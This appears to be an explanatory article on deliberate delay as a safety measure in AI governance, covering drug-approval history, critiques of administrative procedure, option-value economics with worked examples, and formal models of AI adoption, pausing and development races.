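# Deliberate Delay as a Safety Measure in AI Governance

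## What deliberate delay means and why people disagree about it

Deliberate delay is a wait that lawmakers, regulators or companies build into a procedure on purpose, so that evidence, objections or second thoughts can affect the decision. Examples include clinical trials before a drug goes on sale and the rule in some constitutions that parliament must pass an amendment twice, with an election in between. In AI governance, some people want to hold back powerful models until somebody has tested them, while others complain that legislatures and agencies write rules so slowly that the models are released first. Both positions concern procedural friction, the wider term for any required step (a review, a consultation, a vote, a lawsuit) that slows a decision, whether or not that was the aim.

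In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it. This is an example of prior approval, which requires an authority's clearance before an activity can proceed. AI has mostly been under after-the-fact control, which means a company can usually sell a new model without clearance and keep it on the market until an authority forbids it.

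Until 1938 American drugs, too, went on sale without clearance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, recounts the poisonings that led to the change. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze ingredient, and more than 100 people died before FDA inspectors could collect what remained. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

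Suppose a product has a hidden defect that a year of study would find. Under prior approval, the seller waits during that year, and the defect harms only the volunteers in the trials. Under after-the-fact control, the rule-maker waits while the public uses the product and is exposed to the defect. If the product is instead a good medicine with no defect, prior approval keeps it from patients for a year, and some of them may die in that time, whereas a slow rule-maker does no harm. The question of whether to slow down therefore can't be answered without saying whether the seller or the rule-maker would be slowing down.

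Actual regimes blur the line between prior approval and after-the-fact control, and much depends on what happens when the authority doesn't respond. Under the 1938 law, a firm could start selling a drug if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days. In 2026, the status of American AI review is unclear for a different reason. The Trump administration has a framework for reviewing frontier models (models at or near the most capable of their time) before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported in July that the framework would be voluntary, though it remained unclear whether companies could really decline. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing it as a de facto licensing system whose text the government had not released. Members of Congress have meanwhile proposed after-the-fact control.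 *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Federal statute therefore still mostly lets companies release models until someone forbids it, but a large company might not risk relying on that.

### Four things a delay can do

A delay can let evidence arrive, but only if someone gathers it in the meantime. Six months in a warehouse would not have shown that Massengill's elixir was poisonous, while a toxicity test would have shown it much sooner. Delay also matters more when a mistake would be irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo the harm or that undoing it would take far more money or effort than avoiding it. If a firm could withdraw a bad product and leave everyone as they were, it would learn fastest by selling. When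 it can't, waiting has option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists can calculate this value under stated assumptions. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a patient may die before a drug trial ends.

A delay can also let tempers cool, even if no new facts emerge. A legislature that must vote again in six months may drop a measure it passed in a panic. Many constitutions rely on this effect through entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority or two votes separated by time. However, entrenchment protects whichever rule was adopted first, even if it was adopted in a panic.

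A delay between proposing a decision and putting it into effect gives the people affected time to learn about it and object. American agencies must publish most proposed rules and invite comments, and the Congressional Review Act delays major rules for sixty days so that Congress can overturn them. Objections have an effect only if someone has the power to act on them. A person or body that can stop a decision by refusing to approve it is called a veto point, and when a procedure has several veto points, a delay meant to be temporary can easily become permanent.

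Finally, delay makes acting more expensive, because staff and lawyers must be paid during the wait. Whether or not anyone intends it, this screens out some careless projects, along with careful ones whose sponsors run out of money or patience. It also gives people a reason to avoid the delay. Leakage is the movement of activity to people or places that the delay does not bind. Customers may turn to a foreign supplier, but leakage can also happen inside a single firm. *Certified Safe* lists a company deploying an unapproved model internally among the difficulties of licensing AI.

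A delay can have one of these effects without the others. A review can be expensive and produce no evidence, and a comment period can collect a thousand objections without calming anyone, because the people who objected were already calm. Anyone who defends a particular delay should explain which of these effects it has.

### Why rules run behind technology

The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of the law that governs it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this gap as structural, meaning that legal institutions are persistently unable to keep up, and adds that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Part of the slowness is deliberate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for faster action in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but he grants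 that legislation often moves slowly for good reasons.

Acting faster would not solve the problem by itself, because a regulator who acts immediately does so without knowing the technology's effects. David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Later they can see the effects, but by then, as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". Collingridge thought there was a way out of the dilemma, and he wanted forms of control that could adapt as evidence came in.

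Prior approval and after-the-fact control each run into a different half of the dilemma. Under prior approval, a product is still easy to change because nobody depends on it, but the regulator learns only what tests can reveal before real use. With after-the-fact control, the regulator has that knowledge but must deal with a product that hospitals, schools and employers have already built into their work. Delaying release therefore helps to the extent that testing can substitute for use. Testing can do this fairly well for a drug with one purpose and a defined dose. It is harder for a general-purpose AI model, which millions of people will use for tasks its maker never considered.

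Some researchers would rather speed up rule-making than slow down the technology. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that countries that rely on human decision cycles may struggle to compete, and imagines AI agents that know their constituents' values well enough to negotiate limits with corporate AI systems in real time. The paper leaves open how such agents could stay legitimate at speeds that rule out human oversight. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should reduce the friction in getting information but not in deliberation itself, which would exclude part of that plan.

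### The case against procedure

Most critics of procedure now start from *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), an article by Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Bagley uses "proceduralism" to mean all the formal legal obstacles that an agency must get past to complete an action. Each obstacle takes staff time from other work, and obstacles that look reasonable one by one add up. The same few managers handle them, so a minor requirement can hold up several projects at once. The delay then gives opponents time to lobby, build coalitions, or wait for an election that replaces the officials in charge.

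A rule that survives this far can still be blocked by the courts or the White House. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, and a cautious agency will soften or drop a rule to avoid losing. Significant rules must also pass review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office where about four dozen people review between 415 and 831 agency actions a year. The office can reject a rule but has little capacity to demand one. Bagley observes that an agency has reason to fear the office when it wants to do something important, but not when it does nothing.

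Defenders reply that these procedures are neutral, because courts review the repeal of a rule just as they review its adoption. Bagley answers that an agency can gut a rule by no longer enforcing it, without having to give reasons. New risks can also emerge before an agency is allowed to act. In 2019 Bagley listed artificial intelligence among the technologies to which a state biased toward inaction would respond too slowly.

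Bagley's claim that procedure freezes rule-making is disputed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades, found that agencies issued many of them fairly quickly, and took this as evidence against the claim. Bagley objects that such counts are full of routine rules, while the worry concerns economically significant ones, and that an agency afraid of lawsuits may issue many weak rules in place of a few strong ones. Another legal scholar, Aaron Nielson, sees a benefit in making rules hard to withdraw, because firms can then safely make the long-term investments that the rules favour. Bagley accepts the logic but thinks such cases are rare. He also acknowledges that nobody has good evidence on how most procedures affect the balance between efficiency, legal rights and accountability.

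The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson made a related complaint to a wide readership in *Abundance* (2025), which blames layers of well-meant procedure for much of America's failure to build enough housing and clean energy. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, names Klein among the liberals who have embraced Bagley's argument. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, adds a reason to expect AI to make the problem worse. New technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, which makes them harder for courts and Congress to understand. The law has responded by adding procedural checks, which make agencies more rigid without giving the public control over them.

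Mechanick (2026), in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, describes a case in which delay clearly held back the rule-maker. The Federal Trade Commission's "click-to-cancel" rule, meant to make subscriptions easier to cancel, took more than five years to pass through two rounds of proposals, three oral hearings and a benefit-cost analysis. A court then threw it out because the agency had missed an analytical requirement at an early stage. Companies could carry on as before throughout.

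### The case for keeping friction

Mechanick would repeal most of the extra studies and consultations that Congress has added since the 1960s, but keep the duty of agencies to give reasons for what they do. When the Trump administration tried to stop a wind farm that was 80 percent complete, a judge used the general statute that imposes this duty to block the attempt as arbitrary within a month. Mechanick thinks it is wrong to ask whether there is "too much" or "too little" procedure, because the value of one constraint depends on the others around it.

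Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) make a broader case for delay in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They argue that human societies have never agreed on their aims, but got by because information travelled slowly and decisions took time, so bad choices stayed local and contradictory policies could coexist for decades. Advanced AI, in their view, uses up that margin of error by speeding up decisions and tying markets and governments more closely together. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another within milliseconds made prices swing and briefly drained the market of liquidity, and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when an automated warning system brought the world close to nuclear war.

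The paper recommends preserving friction "where friction is functional", through compulsory time delays or several stages of approval for AI-driven decisions with large or irreversible consequences, separation between the people who develop a model and those who deploy it, and limits on the speed of deployment in safety-critical fields. Competitors in finance and aviation already accept constraints of this kind. The argument relies largely on analogy, though, and depends heavily on what counts as "functional". Apart from the scale and reversibility of the decision, the paper gives officials little help in telling a stabilising delay from a useless one beforehand.

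Bagley and Sornette's group disagree less than they seem to. Bagley objects to delays that bind a public agency trying to make a rule, while Sornette and his colleagues mainly want delays that bind whoever is about to let a powerful system act. A person could consistently support both quick regulators and slow releases. But someone has to oversee the slow releases. If Congress created an agency to license AI models, its safety standards would have to go through the same comment periods, White House review and lawsuits as any other rule, and until it had standards, it could either block every model or approve every model.

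A separate objection is that organisations also accumulate risk when they put off using AI, even if they don't build it. David Mussington, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, makes this case in SC World's *The deferral trap*. He argues that the usual reason for waiting, to keep options open until the rules are clear, assumes that conditions stay stable in the meantime. But attackers do not wait for procurement reviews, so defenders who delay fall behind. Their staff also miss the chance to learn how to supervise AI systems by using them, and the organisations have no say in the standards that others are writing now. Mussington proposes "governed adoption", which requires human judgment before any consequential output and an independent record of what the system did. His argument is strongest in cyber defence, where adversaries are active every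 day, and weaker where there is no adversary. It also gives no reason to hurry the release of a new frontier model, which may strengthen attackers too.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Researchers can use formal models to work out exactly when waiting is worthwhile, given how hard the harm is to undo, how quickly knowledge arrives, and what rivals do in the meantime. The answers are only as good as the assumptions about those conditions, so measurements matter. Experiments are the cleanest way to study cooling-off, because a researcher can make some people wait and let others decide at once, but a volunteer making a small choice in a laboratory is very different from a legislature.

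The trade-off between the harms and benefits of delay has come closest to being measured in drug regulation. Because countries have approved the same medicines at different dates, researchers can look for harm both to patients who took an unsafe drug and to those who went without a good one. How far this evidence applies to AI depends on whether anyone can design a pre-release test for a general-purpose model that predicts as much as a clinical trial does. Environmental review has left decades of case files and court records that show who uses delay and what they gain from it. These records leave out the accidents that reviews prevented, so they will tend to make the drawbacks of delay look clearer than the benefits.

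Comparisons of constitutions cover whole societies over long periods, but countries with rigid constitutions also differ from the rest in wealth, age and politics. Recent AI cases are the most directly relevant, but they are few, their outcomes are still unfolding, and the companies that decided whether to wait wrote much of the record.

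## Economic models of when waiting pays

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Two papers showed that this method is unreliable when a project is irreversible and better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer could build on now or later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral.

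A planner who waits a year to build a road through a forest can still build it if the forest turns out to be worth little, whereas building now destroys the forest permanently, even if it later proves valuable. A calculation that uses only the forest's average value leaves out this ability to respond to new information.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, uses Arrow and Fisher's model to calculate the size of the omission. Suppose that in the second year, building on the land looks better on average than leaving it unspoilt. If no new information is coming, the planner should build now whenever building is also better in the first year. If new information is coming, the first-year gain from building must exceed the chance that the land turns out to be worth more unspoilt, multiplied by the loss from having built on it in that case, discounted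 to the present. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave firms much the same rule, which is to invest only when delaying the project costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

Irreversibility makes a project harder to justify but does not rule it out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the 1974 article's point that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. The 1974 proofs covered only all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise linearly with the amount built. Later theorists argued that outside those cases the prospect of learning can lead a planner to commit more rather than less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, re-examined the conditions behind these arguments and found that the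 original result holds widely, with two exceptions that they consider special and probably unimportant in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has built an AI system with a useful life of two years. If the system is safe, it yields benefits of 10 a year. If it is unsafe, it yields nothing and causes a single loss of 200 soon after release. Call the chance that it is unsafe p, and ignore discounting. Releasing the system now is worth

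20(1 − p) − 200p

The company could instead spend the first year on a test that catches a share d of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one. That leaves one year of benefits, and the loss occurs only if the test misses the defect, so waiting is worth

10(1 − p) − 200p(1 − d)

Waiting is therefore better when the expected loss the test prevents, 200pd, is greater than the expected benefit the company gives up, 10(1 − p). With a perfect test (d = 1), waiting is better once p passes 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. At p = 6%, the test must catch more than about 78% of unsafe systems for waiting to be better. If the test catches nothing (d = 0), the company gives up a year of benefits and prevents no loss, so waiting is never better than releasing at once.

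The company can also choose never to release the system, which is worth zero. Without a test, never releasing is the best choice once p exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. The table compares releasing now with waiting for a perfect test and for a mediocre one.

| Chance the system is unsafe | Release now | Wait for a perfect test | Wait for a test that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.4 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
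| 6% | 6.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 9% | 0.2 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 15% | −13.0 | 8.5 | −3.5 |

The mediocre test is worth waiting for only when p is between about 7.7% and 11.1%. Below that range the company should release the system at once, and above it the company should drop the system because too many defects would slip through. A test that catches less than half of unsafe systems isn't worth waiting for at any value of p. This minimum is lower for longer-lived systems, since a year's wait uses up a smaller part of their benefits. If the system would be useful for ten years, a test that catches just over a tenth of unsafe systems can be worth waiting for.

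False alarms make waiting less worthwhile. If the test catches every unsafe system but also rejects one safe system in ten, p must exceed about 5.2% for waiting to be the better choice. Drug regulators face the same trade-off between approving unsafe drugs and rejecting safe ones, and a later section describes how they have set their thresholds.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the full value of waiting from the quasi-option value, which is how much more waiting is worth with the prospect of learning than without it. The quasi-option value is never negative, but it doesn't settle the decision. At p = 3%, waiting for a perfect test is worth 9.7 and waiting a year without any test is worth 3.7, so the quasi-option value is 6. The company should still release the system now, because that is worth 13.4. Under Traeger's rule, waiting is justified when its full value exceeds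 the ordinary net benefit of going ahead. At p = 6%, the full value of waiting is 9.4 and the net benefit of immediate release is 6.8, so the company should wait, even though it would have released the system if it had only checked that the net benefit was positive.

This assumes that the company waits. If the company releases the system and a regulator takes the year to run the same test, the loss of 200 has already happened by the time the result arrives, so the test is worth nothing. The test would keep its value if the harm built up slowly and stopped when the company withdrew the system.

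Waiting can also have irreversible effects. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, uses climate policy as an example. A government that postpones emission cuts avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime is also hard to undo, so a planner has to count both.

### Letting a technology spread slowly

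*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast a general-purpose technology should spread from one sector of the economy to another. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If that happens, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. People learn this at the same speed however many sectors have switched.

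A sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is the extra output from switching today, where O and N are the quality of the old and new technology and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector permanently loses, which is the output of the old technology plus the damage δ beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − gₒ and ρ − gₙ, the discount rate minus each technology's growth rate, converts a growing yearly amount into its present value.

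It follows that adoption should be gradual, starting with the least dangerous uses and speeding up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an expected arrival after 20 years. They also assume that half of the affected sectors can't switch back and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

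In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should, counterintuitively, spread more slowly. First, damage rises with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Second, fast growth makes the distant future count for more. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent yearly damage that starts at 1 and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. Long-run gains also become so large that a few years of delay matter little in comparison, while a permanent mistake matters a great deal.

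Faster growth doesn't delay adoption in every sector, however. With the same figures, the rule lets the safest sector switch after about 9 years if the technology grows quickly and after about 18 if it grows slowly. The faster technology leads in overall adoption until about year 22, then falls behind because the most dangerous sectors wait much longer to adopt it. A regulator following this rule would release the harmless applications of a fast-improving technology early and hold back the harmful ones for a long time.

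Companies in the model slow down on their own, since a disaster would hurt them too. But they count only their own share of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors. For example, disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy and still make money for the platforms. A tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of each sector to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler policy, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free, can also do better than no regulation.

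The advice to go slowly would weaken or reverse under some other assumptions. Faster growth can call for faster adoption if the new technology remains worth using even after a disaster, or if regulation prevents the harmful uses directly. The model also depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge arrives without anyone using the technology. It concerns the use of a technology that improves at a fixed rate whatever anyone does, so it doesn't address a pause in developing frontier models.

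### When only use reveals the harm

Economists were already arguing over that last assumption in 1984, when critics of the option-value result pointed out that a planner may have to develop a site to learn anything about it. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but thought planners could often learn without developing. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without anyone cutting the forest down.

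*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies the dispute to AI in a two-period model. AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, a larger harm h. The planner initially believes AI is harmful with probability μ and gives the second period weight β. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it in the first period, the planner finds out with probability x. The planner is therefore more likely to discover the harm when adoption is wider, and cannot discover it if no one adopts AI.

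If the planner can withdraw AI at no further cost, full adoption in the first period is worth b − μh + β(1 − μ)b. The last term is the benefit of carrying on in the second period if no harm has appeared. This total is positive when

μ < (1 + β)b / (h + βb)

(The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff formula gives a plus.) Suppose the harm is five times the benefit and β is 0.9. A planner who ignored learning would refuse AI if the chance of harm were above 20%, but one who takes learning into account should adopt it up to about 32%. Between 20% and 32%, the second planner accepts an average loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

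If nobody can withdraw AI once adopted, the value of learning is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the initial level of adoption. The value is zero with no adoption, because the planner learns nothing, and with full adoption, because no decision remains for the knowledge to improve. With the same numbers, a planner who can learn should start with about 73% adoption if they put the chance of harm at 15%, and about 44% if they put it at 22%. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt fully at 15% and not at all at 22%. At 25%, even the planner who can learn should not adopt.

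Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm at a fixed rate regardless of how much AI is used, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, relative to a planner who can't learn. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI on current beliefs.

| How people learn | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
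|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; mild pessimists speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Which row applies is a factual question, and the answer probably differs from one harm to another. Gans expects lab tests to work where the process being tested behaves the same way in the real world, as with medicines and building materials, and to do worse where people change their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have broad effects once everybody uses it. A lab can far more easily test whether a model helps someone make a weapon than how the model will affect schools.

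The argument for releasing AI quickly also depends on a regulator noticing the harm and acting on it. If a regulator takes five years over a rule, as the Federal Trade Commission did with subscription cancellations, a harmful product stays in use for that time and may then be hard to remove. Slow rule-making can therefore move a technology from the left-hand column of the table to the right. The argument also doesn't apply to a harm so large that there is no second period. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and largely sets aside the risk of catastrophe from more general AI.

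*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from an investment firm, models a company that can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a limited pilot. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Rapid progress can also make full deployment less attractive today, because a system installed now may not be able to benefit from next year's models. The analysis covers only the company's own profits, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

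### Pausing when the danger is already present

In the worked example, nothing bad can happen during the wait. A developer that already runs a powerful model is in a different position, because that model stays dangerous while the developer pauses work on the next one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds this into a model of a frontier AI company. (Li Gan, the author, is an economist at Texas A&M University and a different person from Joshua Gans.) The company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At any moment, the hazard, or monthly rate at which a catastrophic loss of control over AI would occur, is

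hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is how capable the company's best model is, and speed is how fast F is rising. The term h(F) is the danger of operating such a model, and k(F) × speed is the danger of moving to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. While it lasts, a pause removes the second danger but not the first.

A short pause is worth mA − w per month, where m is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of staying with the current model. The value is highest at the start, when the current model is fairly harmless and most of the danger lies ahead. In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and a pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile at about month 16, when the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains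 ahead.

The scenario's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI development proceeds at full speed. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk to 40%, matching the group's estimate for a system of risk limits. The benefit of a pause in this scenario is therefore partly assumed, and Gan says the numbers are not estimates.

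The more informative result concerns what a regulator can promise. Suppose the regulator wants to keep the hazard below a ceiling and also wants no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. However the company arranges its work, development must last at least

T ≥ ln(h/c) / (a × s)

where h is the danger of operating the final model before any safety work, c is the ceiling, s is the fastest possible rate of learning and a is the productivity of safety research relative to the scenario. With h at 57 times the ceiling, this comes to 17.2 months if a is 1. The time available is 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

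Gan then finds a policy that comes close to this limit. The company spends a year doing only safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, the company can follow the path using an eighth of its computers instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at 69% the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

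The company could also develop further and pause later, when stronger models might make safety research more productive. For a pause of fixed length, starting at the later date t₂ is safer than starting at t₁ only if

∫ from t₂ to T of λ(u)[e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(u)[1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + (E₂ − E₁)

λ(u) is the hazard at time u without a pause, z₁ and z₂ are the knowledge from the earlier and later pauses that is still useful at u, and E₁ and E₂ are the danger from the existing model during each pause. The left side is the extra protection that the later pause gives after t₂. The right side is the protection lost between the two dates, plus any extra danger from pausing with a stronger model.

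In the main scenario, pausing at the start is best and cuts the risk by about 60 percentage points. This is still true if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If instead half the early knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the best start is month 2, but it is only negligibly better than pausing immediately. If both happen, the best start is month 9, which cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. The ceiling can override this ranking, since a pause that starts after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling is too late, however much the company would learn from it.

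Gan also finds an exception to the rule that waiting without learning anything never helps. If computing power keeps growing during an initial 12-month pause, the company later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. The chance of catastrophe falls by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This assumes that each advance is no more dangerous when advances come faster. If it is, the stored-up computing power could increase the risk instead. When safety research achieves nothing, limits that merely slow research increase the risk, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety work raises the risk by about 5 points, and making researchers use older models raises it by about 17.

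### What the models leave open

Formal models are good at ruling out general claims. Anyone who says that a pause is always prudent, or that delay has no benefits, has to explain which of the conditions above they reject. The models also show what researchers would need to measure: how many unsafe systems a test catches, whether harm shows up before wide use, and how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Nobody has good data on any of these for frontier AI.

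Evidence on the size of option value is thin even in environmental economics, where the idea began. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified saving more forest but affected the result much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, in which the value they placed on being able to wait and learn was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Results this different give little reason to assume that the value of waiting in the case of AI is either trivial or decisive.

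*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. With realistic attitudes to risk, the planner would pay a great deal, and might prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour if some of the risk remains. This preference can reverse if human welfare can rise without limit, because enormous gains then outweigh the chance of extinction. No measurement will settle whether welfare has a limit, which is as much a philosophical question as an economic one.

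An economist can estimate the probability of being unable to switch back, but somebody has to decide, outside the model, which losses count as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The death of a patient waiting for an AI-designed drug and a profession's loss of skills to automation could both count, and including only one would bias the result.

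The calculations also assume that a single decision-maker controls the pace, or that rivals impose a fixed deadline. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous system while a company waits, the company gives up the benefits of releasing earlier, and the loss it hoped to avoid may happen anyway.

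## Models of waiting when competitors do not

Suppose the company in the worked example waits a year for a perfect test, while a rival has a system with the same hidden defect. Let r be the chance that the rival releases it during that year. The test keeps the company's own system off the market if it is unsafe, but the rival can still cause the loss of 200, so waiting is worth

10(1 − p) − 200pr

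At p = 6%, the payoff from waiting is 9.4 − 12r, compared with 6.8 from releasing at once, so waiting is better only if r is below about 22%. If the rival is certain to release, the loss does not affect the comparison, and releasing at once is better.

That threshold assumes the two systems share a defect. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions, with the chance that the company's system is unsafe held at 6%.

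| The rival's system | Waiting is better if r is below |
|---|---|
| Unsafe exactly when the company's is | 22% |
| Unsafe in half of those cases | 43% |
| Unsafe in a fifth of those cases | Any value |
| Has an unrelated defect, also with a 6% chance | Any value |
| Shares the defect and has others (12% chance in all); the rival ignores what the company does | 22% |
| The same, but the rival stays out if the company releases first | 11% |

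If the defects are unrelated, waiting removes the company's own danger but doesn't affect the rival's. If the rival will release anyway, how dangerous it is doesn't change the threshold, because that danger exists whether or not the company waits. A careless rival is therefore a reason to hurry only if hurrying would keep that rival off the market.

These figures also count only the benefits of the company's own system. If customers could use an equally good rival system in the meantime, then at p = 6% the public would never be worse off because the company waited. Either the rival releases and the public faces the same gamble as it would have anyway, or the rival holds back and the public benefits from the test. The company loses, because its customers go elsewhere, and models of AI races are mostly about that private loss.

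### The standard race model

Most later models refer back to the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams.

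Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams take half of full precautions and five teams take a fifth.

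Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

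Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

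Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects reaching its goal to leave it worse off.

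### Whether danger slows a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies would keep racing however bad the possible disaster. In this model, two players are already racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to whoever deploys first, and a disaster would ruin both. The loss from ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, so it does not affect a player's decision about whether to go first. Players therefore deploy systems with a negative expected value, and they do so under a wider range of conditions as the potential disaster gets worse. Tan proposes making the deployer legally liable for the ruin of both players, or making the winner share the prize.

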